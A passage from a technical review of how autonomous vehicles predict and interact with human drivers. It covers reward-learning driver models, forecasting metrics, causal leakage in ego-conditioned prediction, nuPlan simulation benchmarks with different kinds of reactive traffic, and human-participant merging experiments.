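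An AV that relied on this model might accelerate just as a neighbouring driver pulled out, if the model had wrongly predicted that the driver would stay in lane. It might also hold back unnecessarily if the model predicted that drivers would cut in later and closer than they really do.

### Why the fitted drivers crashed

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the collision feature, which depends on distance but not on closing speed. Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a truck travelling at 22 m/s. In the left lane, a car 20 m ahead is travelling at 32 m/s. Most people would move left, because they would reach the truck in five seconds while the other car is pulling away.

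The model sees this choice differently. Its collision penalty falls with the distance x along the road as

e^(−x²/(2σ²)),

where σ was 15 m in one of the two best settings that Siebinga and colleagues found. The penalty is about 0.03 for staying behind the truck and 0.41 for moving behind the car, so changing lane makes it 14 times larger. The fitting procedure can explain the human's choice only by concluding that this person hardly minds being near other cars, and it sets a low collision weight. The fitted driver still has no reason to enter the left lane, so it stays where it is. It then hits the truck, because the low weight gives it little reason to brake.

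Siebinga and colleagues would have expected the flawed feature to cause badly timed lane changes if the weights had been chosen by hand. Fitting the weights to real drivers made the model worse, and they doubt that more data would help much. They recommend replacing the flawed feature with one based on time to collision.

The fitted drivers also planned only five video frames ahead, or 0.2 s, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 6 m. A person may join a slow, crowded left lane to pass a truck later, but no choice of weights can make that worthwhile within 0.2 s. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of steps from the original work and the length of each step from the recordings. A longer planning horizon might well have prevented some of the crashes, since the model would have accounted for the truck earlier. The 26.7% collision rate is therefore strong evidence about this reward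 function at this horizon, but much weaker evidence about reward-learning models in general.

The researchers tested only one model and did not connect it to a planner. They accept that a driver model can be wrong and still be good enough, if the AV remains safe when it acts on the wrong predictions. The study also looked at drivers who chose to change lane, whereas a merging AV mainly needs to know how the driver behind will react. A model could predict one of these behaviours badly and the other adequately.

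### What an average position error hides

Most researchers judge forecasts by a single number, the average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = sum of the distances between predicted and actual positions / number of time steps.

Average position error can favor a forecast that misses a lane change over one that predicts it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 3.5 m to the left, into the AV's lane, over four seconds. A forecast that gets the car's speed right but keeps it in its original lane has an error that grows from 0 to 3.5 m and averages about 1.75 m. A forecast that predicts the lane change correctly but has the car going 2 m/s too slowly has an error that grows to 8 m and averages about 4 m, more than twice as much.

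A model with a small average error can still predict a collision that never happened, since a predicted path only a metre or two to one side of the real one may run through another car. Siebinga and colleagues therefore consider average errors, such as those Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues reported for merges, only rudimentary evidence that a model captures human behaviour.

Many benchmarks let a network offer six paths and score only the one closest to the recorded path. This avoids penalising a network for listing alternatives, but the score ignores how likely the network rated each path. If the recorded driver changed lanes, a network that listed the lane change as its least likely path gets full credit, even though a planner that uses only the most likely path would never consider it.

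### From accurate forecasts to good driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more accurate forecasts lead to better driving. The researchers combined eight forecasting methods with two planners in a simulator of crowded city traffic. The simpler planner treated forecasts as certain and looked only a short time ahead. The other, DESPOT, assigned probabilities to uncertain outcomes, as POMDP planners do, and accounted for other road users' reactions. For each forecasting method, the AV drove 50 short routes, and the researchers combined its safety, speed and comfort into one score.

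Accuracy on recordings from the same simulator had no significant relation to this score. With DESPOT, larger errors even tended to go with better driving. Tran and colleagues then measured the errors that each method made while it was actually guiding the AV. On a scale where −1 would mean that driving improved exactly in line with accuracy, their figures imply these correlations:

| Planner | Errors on recordings | Errors while driving |
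|---|---|---|
| Simpler planner | about 0 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT | about +0.65 | −0.51 |

The paper attributes most of the mismatch to what it calls the dynamics gap. A forecast changes how the AV drives, which changes how others respond, and the recordings contain none of those responses. Causation may also run partly the other way, since an AV that drives erratically could make the people around it harder to predict. The figures are rough because they come from only eight methods, all tested in simulation.

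The crude constant-velocity forecast also did well largely because it was fast to compute, which left the planner more time to search for a good plan. It took a thousandth of a second per forecast and scored 0.753 with the DESPOT planner running in real time. HiVT, a neural network that takes in the map and neighbouring road users, took 24 times as long and scored 0.616. When the planner had 30 times as long to search, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

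Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, found that the value of a good forecast depends on the planner. They used 50 recorded nuPlan scenes in which the AV and another road user were heading for the same spot at about the same time. With a planner that considered only the likeliest path, simple forecasts based on present motion worked as well as the best neural networks. The neural networks worked clearly better with a planner that prepared for several possible paths and delayed committing to one. Among the networks, accuracy still mattered little, and driving was at least as good with a version of one network that had 86% fewer parameters than the original.

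Bouzidi and colleagues also gave both planners the road users' true future paths. The simpler planner still caused collisions in 12% of the scenes, compared with 2% for the other planner, so better forecasts alone would not have made it safe. However, the other road users replayed their recorded paths whatever the AV did, which gave both planners a perfect forecast that no real AV could have.

They also found that the simpler planner drove jerkily when its forecasts jumped between manoeuvres from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between this kind of inconsistency and driving quality, perhaps because their planners worked differently.

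Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) did find a link between forecasting error and driving performance. Waymo trained a single network design at many sizes, and both forecasting errors and failures in simulated driving fell as the computing used in training grew. The report suggests that earlier studies found no such link because they compared networks with different designs and training goals. That seems plausible, and the findings are compatible. A more accurate version of the same network will probably drive better, but a lower error is a poor reason to choose one design over another. Waymo's test rewarded imitation as well as safety, because the AV also failed if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

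A better measure may narrow the gap between results on recorded driving and results in interactive simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for systems that plan the AV's own path. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with performance in interactive simulation. Across eight, a score that combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the simulation did (rank correlation 0.90).

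### Seeing a merge and making one

Recordings have a more fundamental limitation for ego-conditioned prediction. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* explains that engineers train an ego-conditioned network on the path the ego vehicle actually took, but the planner later uses the network to assess other paths. The recorded driver may have chosen that path because of a cue that the recording missed.

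In 100 hypothetical encounters between a merging car and a car behind it, the driver behind is willing to make room in 40 and unwilling in 60. The merging driver can usually tell from cues whether the other driver is willing.

| Driver behind | Encounters | Human merges | Driver behind then slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Unwilling | 60 | 4 | 1 |

The log contains 40 merges, and the driver behind slowed in 37 of them. A network trained on it would predict that a merge makes the other driver slow 92.5% of the time. But an AV that merged without reading the cues would meet willing and unwilling drivers in their true proportions. The chance that the driver behind slows would then be

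0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%.

In the merging game described earlier, merging was worthwhile only above 80%. If the AV relied on the log's figure, it would merge when it should not.

Causal theory calls the distinction between these two probabilities seeing versus doing. A recorded merge is evidence that the other driver was willing, but an AV learns nothing about the other driver by deciding to merge. If the recordings include which drivers were willing, an analyst can do the calculation above, although the 25% for unwilling drivers is based on four encounters, because people rarely cut in on someone who looks determined to keep going. Without that information, more recordings of the same kind would only make the 92.5% more precise.

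Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, demonstrated a related error in which the AV's future path reveals the other driver's behaviour. They simulated two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths crossed. One represented a human driver travelling at 8 m/s, and the other a robot car at 5 m/s. The human would normally go first, but the robot planned to accelerate hard, to 10 m/s. They first modelled both cars with a version of the IDM plus random variation. In the runs where the robot happened to follow its planned path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they instead made the robot accelerate regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes kept going, and braked much later when yielding.

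This happens because a car governed by the model keeps accelerating towards the crossing mainly when the other car is already slowing, so its complete path indicates that the human yielded. A predictor that receives this path makes predictions as if the human had known the robot's plan in advance, even though no designer chose that assumption.

Tang and colleagues found the same leak in Trajectron++, a widely used forecasting network, using real recordings. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds of motion into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other road users' motion over the first two seconds. The later parts should not have helped, because nobody could have reacted to them yet, but each helped about a third as much as the first. When they blocked the input responsible, the later parts contributed almost nothing.

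The average effect was only about 5 mm of position error for each later part, but few of the scenes involved much interaction. Standard tests can also favour the faulty version. On a score based on the probability the network assigned to the real outcome, adding the ego vehicle's path as an input improved the leaking network's result by 13.4% and the corrected one's by only 4.8%. Some of the 10% improvement that Tolstaya and colleagues found could have the same cause, since their model also received the other vehicle's complete future path.

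### Reactions to actions nobody took

Engineers can remove the leak by building forecasts in time order. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) requires causal consistency, which means that if two candidate plans are identical up to some moment, their forecasts must also be identical up to that moment. Suppose the car drifts towards the lane marking for a second in both plans, then merges in one and turns back in the other. The driver behind must behave identically in both forecasts during that first second.

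*MotionLM* (2023) describes a network that works step by step in time order, like the SMART network described earlier. Its half-second step is fairly realistic because drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

A network that respects the order of events can still predict 92.5%, because the willing drivers' willingness came before the merge and influenced both cars. *MotionLM* acknowledges that such hidden causes generally prevent a network from learning the effects of interventions from observation alone. To estimate the effect of a merge from the log, developers have to assume that the log includes everything that influenced both drivers. Ma and colleagues argue that developers should state such assumptions explicitly.

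Another option is to take the missing actions and record what happens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interaction-aware Motion Prediction Model for Decision-making in Autonomous Driving*, let a simulated AV do this at an intersection, in a merge and while overtaking. The AV initially headed straight for its goal without regard for safety, but did so less and less often as training went on. The forecasting network learned from the reactions this provoked. The AV performed better when its forecasts took its plan into account, and this exploration raised its success rate in later tests.

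The AV's exploratory choices didn't depend on cues missing from the network's input, so this method largely avoids confusing what the AV's actions cause with what merely accompanies them. But the reactions came from the simulator's driver models, so the network learned how those models respond. Using the same method to learn how people respond would require an AV to cut in front of them on a public road without regard for safety.

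## Simulation tests with simple and realistic traffic

In a simulator, researchers can compare many planners on the same scenes and let an AV cut in front of people without hurting anyone. The benchmark they use most is nuPlan, which Karnchanachari and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each test starts at a moment in a recording, and the planner drives the car that made the recording for 15 seconds. The planner receives every road user's true position, so sensor errors don't affect the results. The simulator controls all the other road users, and changing how it moves them can change a planner's score by more than ten points out of 100.

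### How nuPlan scores a drive

The score for one scene is

penalties × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Progress is the distance the AV covers along the route, divided by the distance the human driver covered. A penalty sets the whole score to zero if the AV has an at-fault crash with another road user, leaves the drivable area or makes almost no progress.

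Suppose an AV that waits for a later gap covers four-fifths of the human's distance but loses no other points. It scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 94 out of 100. A perfect merge scores 100 and an at-fault crash scores 0. Merging therefore has the higher average score whenever the chance of a crash is below about 6%, although no one would accept a risk that high on a real road to save three seconds.

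nuPlan's fault rules also favour a merging AV. They don't penalise the AV when another car hits it from behind, and the time-to-collision term ignores cars behind it. If the AV has finished changing lanes and the driver behind then hits it, the AV loses no points for the crash. No term measures how hard the AV makes other drivers brake, so a planner could score well even if it forces them to brake hard.

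### Three kinds of traffic

In log replay, if the human driver in the AV's position stayed in lane, the car behind keeps driving at 20 m/s and does not react to the AV.

nuPlan's standard reactive cars follow the centre of their lane and use the IDM to set their speed. They respond to whatever lies in their path. Karnchanachari and colleagues suggest stretching each car's outline forward in proportion to its speed, so that a car angled into the lane counts sooner. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded paths in both modes, so the scores don't show how planners deal with people who step out or hold back because of the AV.

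Learned reactive agents choose their moves with a neural network trained on recorded driving. The driver behind can slow down when the AV starts to drift, or change lanes to get out of the way. These agents are more flexible than IDM cars, but they may have learned the wrong reaction.

### The case for a simple planner

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, gave the strongest evidence that simple models are enough. Their planner, PDM-Closed, assumes that all other road users will keep their current velocity for the next eight seconds. It combines five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate plans, and an IDM rule sets the acceleration in each. The planner simulates all 15 for four seconds, scores them and carries out the best, or brakes hard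 if it expects a crash within two seconds.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 93 in log replay and 92 among IDM cars. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72, below the 76 and 77 of a plain IDM planner, which only follows the car ahead. A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned part changed only the plan beyond two seconds, which the simulated car's controller doesn't use, so only the rules affected how the car drove.

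Dauner and colleagues also tested the planner without its constant-velocity forecast. Its score among IDM cars fell from 92 to 86, which would still have beaten the learned planners it was compared with. Most nuPlan scenes seem to need little prediction.

Two features of PDM-Closed limit what we can conclude about the merge from its success. Its internal scoring closely resembles nuPlan's own, so it optimizes almost directly for a high score, whereas the learned planners were trained to imitate people. It also never changes lanes, which Dauner and colleagues explain by noting that attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes. It therefore seldom has to predict whether another driver will let it in. The result is good evidence that constant-velocity forecasts suffice for following a lane through city traffic, but it isn't evidence about cutting in.

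Learned planners have since nearly caught up. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a small network by trial and error on 500 million simulated steps, rewarding it mainly for how much of its route it completed. It scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 among IDM cars, while PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. It took 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. Planners that imitate recordings remain further behind. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) lists scores for two recent ones, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, that are two to three points below PDM-Closed in log replay and about nine below it among IDM cars. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports further gains for learned planners, mainly in reactive and difficult scenes. On interPlan, a harder set of altered nuPlan scenes, GRID-Planner scored 57 overall, compared with 53 for Diffusion Planner and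 55 for Flow Planner.

### The same planners among learned drivers

These comparisons depend on traffic that Dauner and colleagues themselves criticised. They thought log replay made other drivers too aggressive and the IDM made them too passive. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with SMART, the generative traffic model that Mustafa and colleagues built into their planner. It reran 13 planners and the recorded human drive, which it counts as a fourteenth.

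| Planner | Method | Log replay | IDM cars | SMART cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Trial and error | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, constant-velocity forecasts | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| GameFormer | Learned game between road users, plus rules | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| IDM planner | Car-following rule | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
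| DTPP | Learned forecasts and costs, plus rules | 64 | 64 | 62 |

On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower among SMART cars than among IDM cars. Rule-based planners lost 2 points on average, hybrids about 3, and planners that imitate recordings about 5. Hagedorn and colleagues say the earlier scores were higher because IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early.

They also conclude that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but the ranking changes little in their rounded scores. Apart from ties, only two of the weakest planners swapped places on Val14, and two pairs of planners swapped places on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes. CaRL scored highest on Test14-hard with 82, eight points ahead of PDM-Closed.

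GameFormer and DTPP come closest to computing how others will react, but their scores did not improve in realistic traffic. GameFormer lost 4 points on Val14 and 8 on the hard scenes. DTPP, which started from a much lower score, lost 2 points on Val14 and none on the hard scenes. PDM-Closed, whose forecasts ignore reactions completely, lost 4 and 2 points and kept a lead of at least 11 points over both. The planners differ in too many other ways for this to show that modelling reactions is useless.

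The results by scene type are more surprising. In lane changes, the plain IDM planner gained 9 points with SMART traffic, because cars in the next lane could respond to it before it moved over. With IDM traffic, the planner and the other cars had responded to each other only once they were in the same lane. PDM-Closed lost 14 points in scenes where it only had to follow a moving car. This fits poorly with the expectation, shared by Markkula and Dogar, that simple models work best in car-following. One possible reason is that SMART cars sometimes turn off or stop at the roadside, as real drivers do, which makes the car ahead harder to predict.

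Hagedorn and colleagues then tested lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic, with ten scenes for each.

| Planner | Light | Medium | Dense | Dense, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 54 | 46 | 62 |
| CaRL | 69 | 49 | 29 | 66 |
| Diffusion Planner | 21 | 40 | 27 | 16 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 56 | 12 | 0 | 61 |

The first three columns of scores are for SMART cars. With only ten scenes per cell, one crash can move a score by up to ten points, so the smaller differences mean little, but CaRL's drop from 66 to 29 in dense traffic is too large to ignore. CaRL was trained among IDM cars, which brake for any vehicle that gets in front of them, and its driving probably came to depend on that. Hagedorn and colleagues say that rule-based planners failed less severely because they could stay in their lane. An AV that never changes lanes can therefore get a moderate score in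 this test, even though on a real road it could block the lane behind it.

### A second study with different results

One month later, in *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) also put learned drivers into nuPlan, but they found that realistic traffic lowered the scores of rule-based planners and raised those of most learned ones. Both teams used Test14-hard, and their scores for the human drive and the four planners below agree to within about a point when the other cars are IDM cars. Their disagreement over these five must therefore come from the traffic that replaced the IDM cars.

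| Planner, hard scenes | IDM cars | SMART cars (Hagedorn) | nuPlan-R cars (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PlanTF | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |

In tests by Peng and colleagues, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3 when realistic traffic replaced simple traffic, while PlanTF's rose from 60.3 to 73.4. These results suggest that PDM-Closed, a simple planner, had succeeded only because the traffic was simple.

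The main difference is how many cars react. In the tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART drives all the surrounding vehicles. In nuPlan-R, a learned model drives only those with the highest interaction scores, and the rest replay the recording. The interaction score adds three terms:

closeness + relative speed + difference in heading,

where closeness shrinks exponentially with distance and each term has a weight. The driver behind in the merge is going at the same speed and in the same direction as the AV, so the last two terms are zero. Suppose all weights are 1 and closeness is e^(−distance/30 m). At 15 m, that driver scores 0.61. An oncoming car 30 m away, with the highest relative speed in the scene, scores 0.37 + 1 = 1.37, although it poses no threat. If the simulator picks only a few cars, the one that matters most to the merge may simply replay its recorded path.

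Scores from other papers suggest that nuPlan-R traffic behaves much like log replay. The replay and IDM figures below for Diffusion Planner and the IDM planner come from *LAP* (2025), and those for PDM-Closed come from *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*

| Planner and scenes | Log replay | IDM cars | nuPlan-R cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner, hard | 56.2 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner, hard | 75.4 | 69.0 | 75.7 |
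| PDM-Closed, random | 90.1 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner, random | 88.8 | 82.6 | 88.5 |

All four nuPlan-R scores are within 1.5 points of the log-replay scores, including Diffusion Planner's two, which are about six points away from its scores among IDM cars. Much of what Peng and colleagues observed may therefore be what Jaeger and colleagues had already noted, that planners trained to imitate recordings do well when traffic follows the recording and struggle when it doesn't.

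The choice of hard scenes may also have put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. If these scenes were selected in log replay, traffic that resembles replay would reproduce the same failures, while IDM traffic would turn many of the scenes into different and probably easier situations. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed lost only one point in nuPlan-R and still beat every purely learned planner that Peng and colleagues tested.

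### Why the human driver scored so badly

The recorded human drive scored 68.8 among IDM cars and 85.9 in nuPlan-R. In one sense, IDM traffic penalized normal driving, because people rely on others to make room and IDM cars may not do so. If a human turned left because an oncoming driver slowed down, the same turn will cause a collision with an IDM car that keeps its speed.

But the human driver in these tests is also a replay and can't brake when the traffic does something new. Jaeger and colleagues' separate scores for collisions and progress show the effect. When the traffic on Val14 changed from log replay to IDM, the human drive's total score fell from 93.5 to 80.3 and its collision score from 98.8 to 85.6, both by 13.2 points, while its progress score stayed the same. The recorded driver followed the same path into cars that were no longer where they had been in the original drive.

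A low score for the human drive therefore shows only that the traffic has departed from the recording. If a low score meant unrealistic traffic, SMART would be less realistic than the IDM, because the human drive scored 76 among SMART cars on Val14 and 80 among IDM cars. Likewise, a high score in nuPlan-R is to be expected if most cars stay on their recorded paths.

### Rewards for resembling the human

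Hajieghrary and colleagues at the truck company Torc Robotics proposed another explanation in July 2026. They scored their prototype planner on 25 rules in 150 recorded scenes with IDM traffic. Two of the rules measure how far the AV strays from the human driver's path. The replayed human drive gets a perfect score on them by definition, even if that person drove badly. The planner scored 10.1 points lower than the human drive on those two rules, but only 0.04 points lower on the 16 rules about safety and traffic law. In one crowded scene, it strayed up to 7.7 m from the human's path while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

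The two rules were enough to change whether the planner or the human won more scenes. With all 25 rules, the planner lost to the human drive in 44 scenes and won in 32. With only the safety and traffic rules, it lost in 30 and won in 34. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that the same effect partly explains the shifts in the two nuPlan studies, because reactive traffic makes the human's path harder to follow.

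A reward for resembling the human driver probably explains very little of these results. Their own survey of benchmarks finds no such rule in nuPlan's closed-loop score. The human drive also follows the same path in every kind of traffic, so this reward would give it the same points each time, yet its score on the hard scenes ranged from 64 to 86.

One part of the nuPlan score, progress, does depend on the recording, although the survey doesn't count it. Progress is the distance the AV travels divided by the distance the human driver traveled. If simulated traffic moves more slowly than the real traffic did, a planner loses points for not keeping up with a human who had a clearer road. Hagedorn and colleagues list progress among the terms that fell most with SMART cars. But it makes up only 5/16 of the weighted average, so even a 10% drop in distance would lower the score by about 3 points.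 That could explain much of the typical decline on Val14, but not PlanTF's 13-point rise in nuPlan-R.

### How researchers judge a simulated driver

Because the choice of traffic matters, researchers need a way to tell which traffic is realistic. The best-known test is Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants simulate each recorded scene 32 times for eight seconds, and the organisers use those 32 versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was. If the recorded driver braked gently and 8 of the 32 simulated drivers braked similarly at that moment, the estimated probability of that behaviour is about 25%. The overall score combines many such checks, covering speeds, accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and whether cars stay on the road.

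Hagedorn and colleagues compiled results from the 2024 challenge, in which SMART ranked first.

| Realism score (higher is better) | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds and accelerations | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction with others | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Staying on the road | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.76 |

SMART is clearly more realistic than IDM overall, but mostly because its cars are better at staying on the road. It is only moderately better at interaction and no better at reproducing how people accelerate. On nuPlan, SMART's cars were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. However, a driver who behaved sensibly but differently from the recording would also score badly on this measure.

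Hagedorn and colleagues also simplified SMART when they put it into nuPlan. Their version always picks the most likely move instead of sampling from the possible ones, which makes the tests repeatable. If 70% of drivers would yield to a merging AV and 30% would close the gap, every simulated driver in that situation yields. The tests leave out the rarer refusals to yield, which theory suggests are the most dangerous for an overconfident planner, so the simulated traffic may still be too easy.

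Peng and colleagues instead compared the whole spread of their agents' behaviour with the recordings. The variety of paths in nuPlan-R nearly matched that of real traffic (0.987 against 0.988 on their scale), while IDM cars scored 0.841. Part of this match is to be expected, since some of the cars in nuPlan-R replay recorded driving.

SPACeR, a training method published in 2026, tries to make simulated drivers both reactive and human-like. To keep self-play from settling on habits that no human has, it adds a reference model trained on recorded driving, which rates each move by how likely a person would be to make it. In simplified form, a driver's reward becomes

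reward for driving well + α × ln(probability that a person would do this).

When α is 1, the penalty is 0.7 for a move that people make half the time and 4.6 for one they make 1% of the time, so the driver chooses the unusual move only when it gains a lot. A second term keeps the driver's overall mix of moves close to the reference model's. The network is much smaller and faster than a model like SMART, so developers could use it to train planners as well as test them. Such training might help with failures like CaRL's in dense traffic, which Hagedorn and colleagues also hope to reduce by training planners among more realistic cars.

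Few planner studies have adopted learned traffic. *CarPLAN* (2026) still uses IDM cars for its reactive nuPlan test, while *Driving is a Game* reports results for log replay, IDM cars and SMART cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive, normal and cautious learned drivers. On one of its two sets of scenes, SMART, used as a planner, scored 21.5 among cautious drivers, 27.7 among IDM cars, 34.9 among aggressive drivers and 37.7 in log replay. Cautious traffic was the hardest for it, which suggests that passive traffic is not necessarily easy. On the other set, its scores varied much less, from 42.8 to 49.6.

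### People reacting to people

All these simulated drivers learned from recordings. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues always had a person drive the recording car so that planners wouldn't imitate the habits of automated cars. A network trained on this data therefore gets examples of how people in four cities respond to a careful human driver in a minivan with sensors on its roof, but none of how they respond to an AV that stops at the end of a merging lane for no obvious reason.

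The Sim Agents Challenge can't reveal this gap because the entrant's model drives the recording car as well as the cars around it, so every simulated driver reacts to cars that behave roughly as if a person were driving. A model could win the challenge and still respond wrongly to an AV that brakes earlier or merges more abruptly than people do.

Training simulated drivers on recordings also conflates what drivers did in those recordings with how they would respond to an AV's actions. In the invented example from the previous section, drivers slowed in 92.5% of recorded merges, but only 55% would slow for an AV that couldn't read the cues. Simulated drivers trained on those merges would slow for the AV far too often, and a planner trained on the same recordings would expect them to, so the planner's error wouldn't show up until the AV was on the road.

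A nuPlan scene also lasts only 15 seconds, and its simulated drivers start the next one with no memory of the AV. Tests of this kind therefore can't detect whether people gradually learn that AVs always back off, as game theory predicts.

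## Experiments with human participants

Recorded merges overrepresent drivers who were willing to make room. In an experiment, an AV can cut in on every driver, including those unwilling to make room, and the reactions come from people rather than from a driver model.

### Making people brake or move over

Sadigh and colleagues tested whether their planner, which models the driver's action as the best response to the AV's plan, could influence real people as it had influenced simulated ones. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control drives, the AV earned a reward only for its speed and for avoiding collisions. In the others, it also earned a reward if the person slowed down, moved to a particular side or went first at an intersection.

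The AV influenced people's driving as intended in all three scenarios. People drove more slowly when it merged in front of them than in the control drives, where nothing held them up. When it blocked two lanes, they steered towards the side it had left open. At the intersection, they mostly crossed second in the control drives and first when the AV was programmed to make them go first. Each difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, although all the data came from the same ten people.

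A planner that models other drivers as unresponsive to it could not have predicted these reactions. But the study is weaker evidence that drivers calculate a best reply, because an IDM driver would also brake for a car that merged in front, and almost anyone would steer around a blocked lane. To support the best-response model in particular, the experiment needed a situation in which that model and a simpler one predict different reactions. People's speeds changed in the predicted direction but did not match those of the model's ideal driver.

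Another study tested probing on eight people, who drove either attentively or while distracted. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that the study relied mostly on inspecting averaged paths by eye. It systematically analysed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person yielded.

### What it is like to meet the planner

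Scarì and colleagues argue that researchers usually judge interaction-aware planners by collisions, speed and computing time, and rarely ask the people who drive near them. Their framework adds these people's experience and has four domains: the AV's ability to complete the interaction, the effort it demands of the other driver, its effect on how safe that driver feels, and how the driver perceives its behaviour.

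The researchers applied the framework to a version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues. Ten pairs of participants wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and drove either on a motorway or on its on-ramp. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 merges, half with the other participant and half with the AV. The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other. The AVs were green or grey and the participants' cars were blue or yellow, so that people could say afterwards whether the cars had behaved differently.

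| Domain | Measure | Result with the AV, compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Collisions | 11 against 3, not a statistically significant difference |
| Ability | Who merged first | People on the ramp merged ahead less often |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Longer in both lanes |
| Effect | Safety reported with buttons on the steering wheel | People felt safe less often |
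| Perception | Questionnaire | 13 of 20 noticed a difference between the cars |

The planner looks roughly as good as a person on collisions and merging order, although 14 collisions are too few to rule out a real difference in safety. The other measures are less favourable. Several participants found the AVs unpredictable or aggressive, and one said that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The planner's driver model assumes that the other driver knows the planner's entire plan, but people could not always tell whether the AV was about to speed up or stop.

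Some of the awkwardness may come from the setup. Scarì and colleagues had to retune the planner's reward for their simulator, so a better-tuned version might have seemed more natural. The virtual cars had no mirrors, and most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology. Scarì and colleagues interpret the longer looking times as mental effort, but total looking time would also rise if encounters with the AV lasted longer.

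### Two people in one merge

Knowing how two people negotiate a merge helps in deciding how an AV should do it. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals*, analysed an experiment with nine pairs of volunteers. The two people in each pair sat on opposite sides of a curtain and wore noise-cancelling headphones, so they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. Each watched the road from above and used pedals to control the speed of a car that steered itself.

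Both cars started at about 10 m/s on separate roads that joined into one. The participants first went through a 50 m tunnel, where they could watch but not act, and then had another 50 m, or about five seconds, to avoid a collision. The researchers varied which car was ahead (by up to 4 m at the merge point) and which was faster (by 0.8 m/s). Neither driver had priority. Each of the nine pairs drove 11 starting conditions ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

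Participants typically chose an acceleration, held it for a while and then changed it at a distinct moment, rather than adjusting it continuously as a driver who was always optimising would. In some pairs one driver made nearly all the adjustments, while in others both contributed. Even for the same pair in the same starting condition, the gap at the merge point ranged from almost nothing to 9 m, so a planner that relied on one typical gap would often have been wrong.

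Which car went first was much easier to predict. Siebinga concludes that the order depended mostly on the cars' positions and speeds at the start rather than on differences between drivers. The car that was due to reach the merge point first usually went first. When both were due at the same moment, the slower car went first more often, probably because it was nearer the merge point during the approach. A simple statistical model may therefore predict the order of a merge quite well, even if it can't predict how much room each driver will leave.

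The instructions probably made the merges more cooperative than real ones. Participants had to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, and their steering wheels vibrated when they departed from that speed. They gained nothing by going first, unlike a commuter who is late for work. Each person also met the same partner 110 times, so they had many chances to learn that partner's habits.

### Plans, beliefs and acceptable risk

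The Communication-Enabled Interaction model explains such merges without assuming that drivers are rational or know each other's strategies. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, give each driver a plan, a belief about the other driver and a level of risk that they will accept. The plan is a definite sequence of future positions, chosen for comfort and a preferred speed:

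cost = sum over time of [(speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²].

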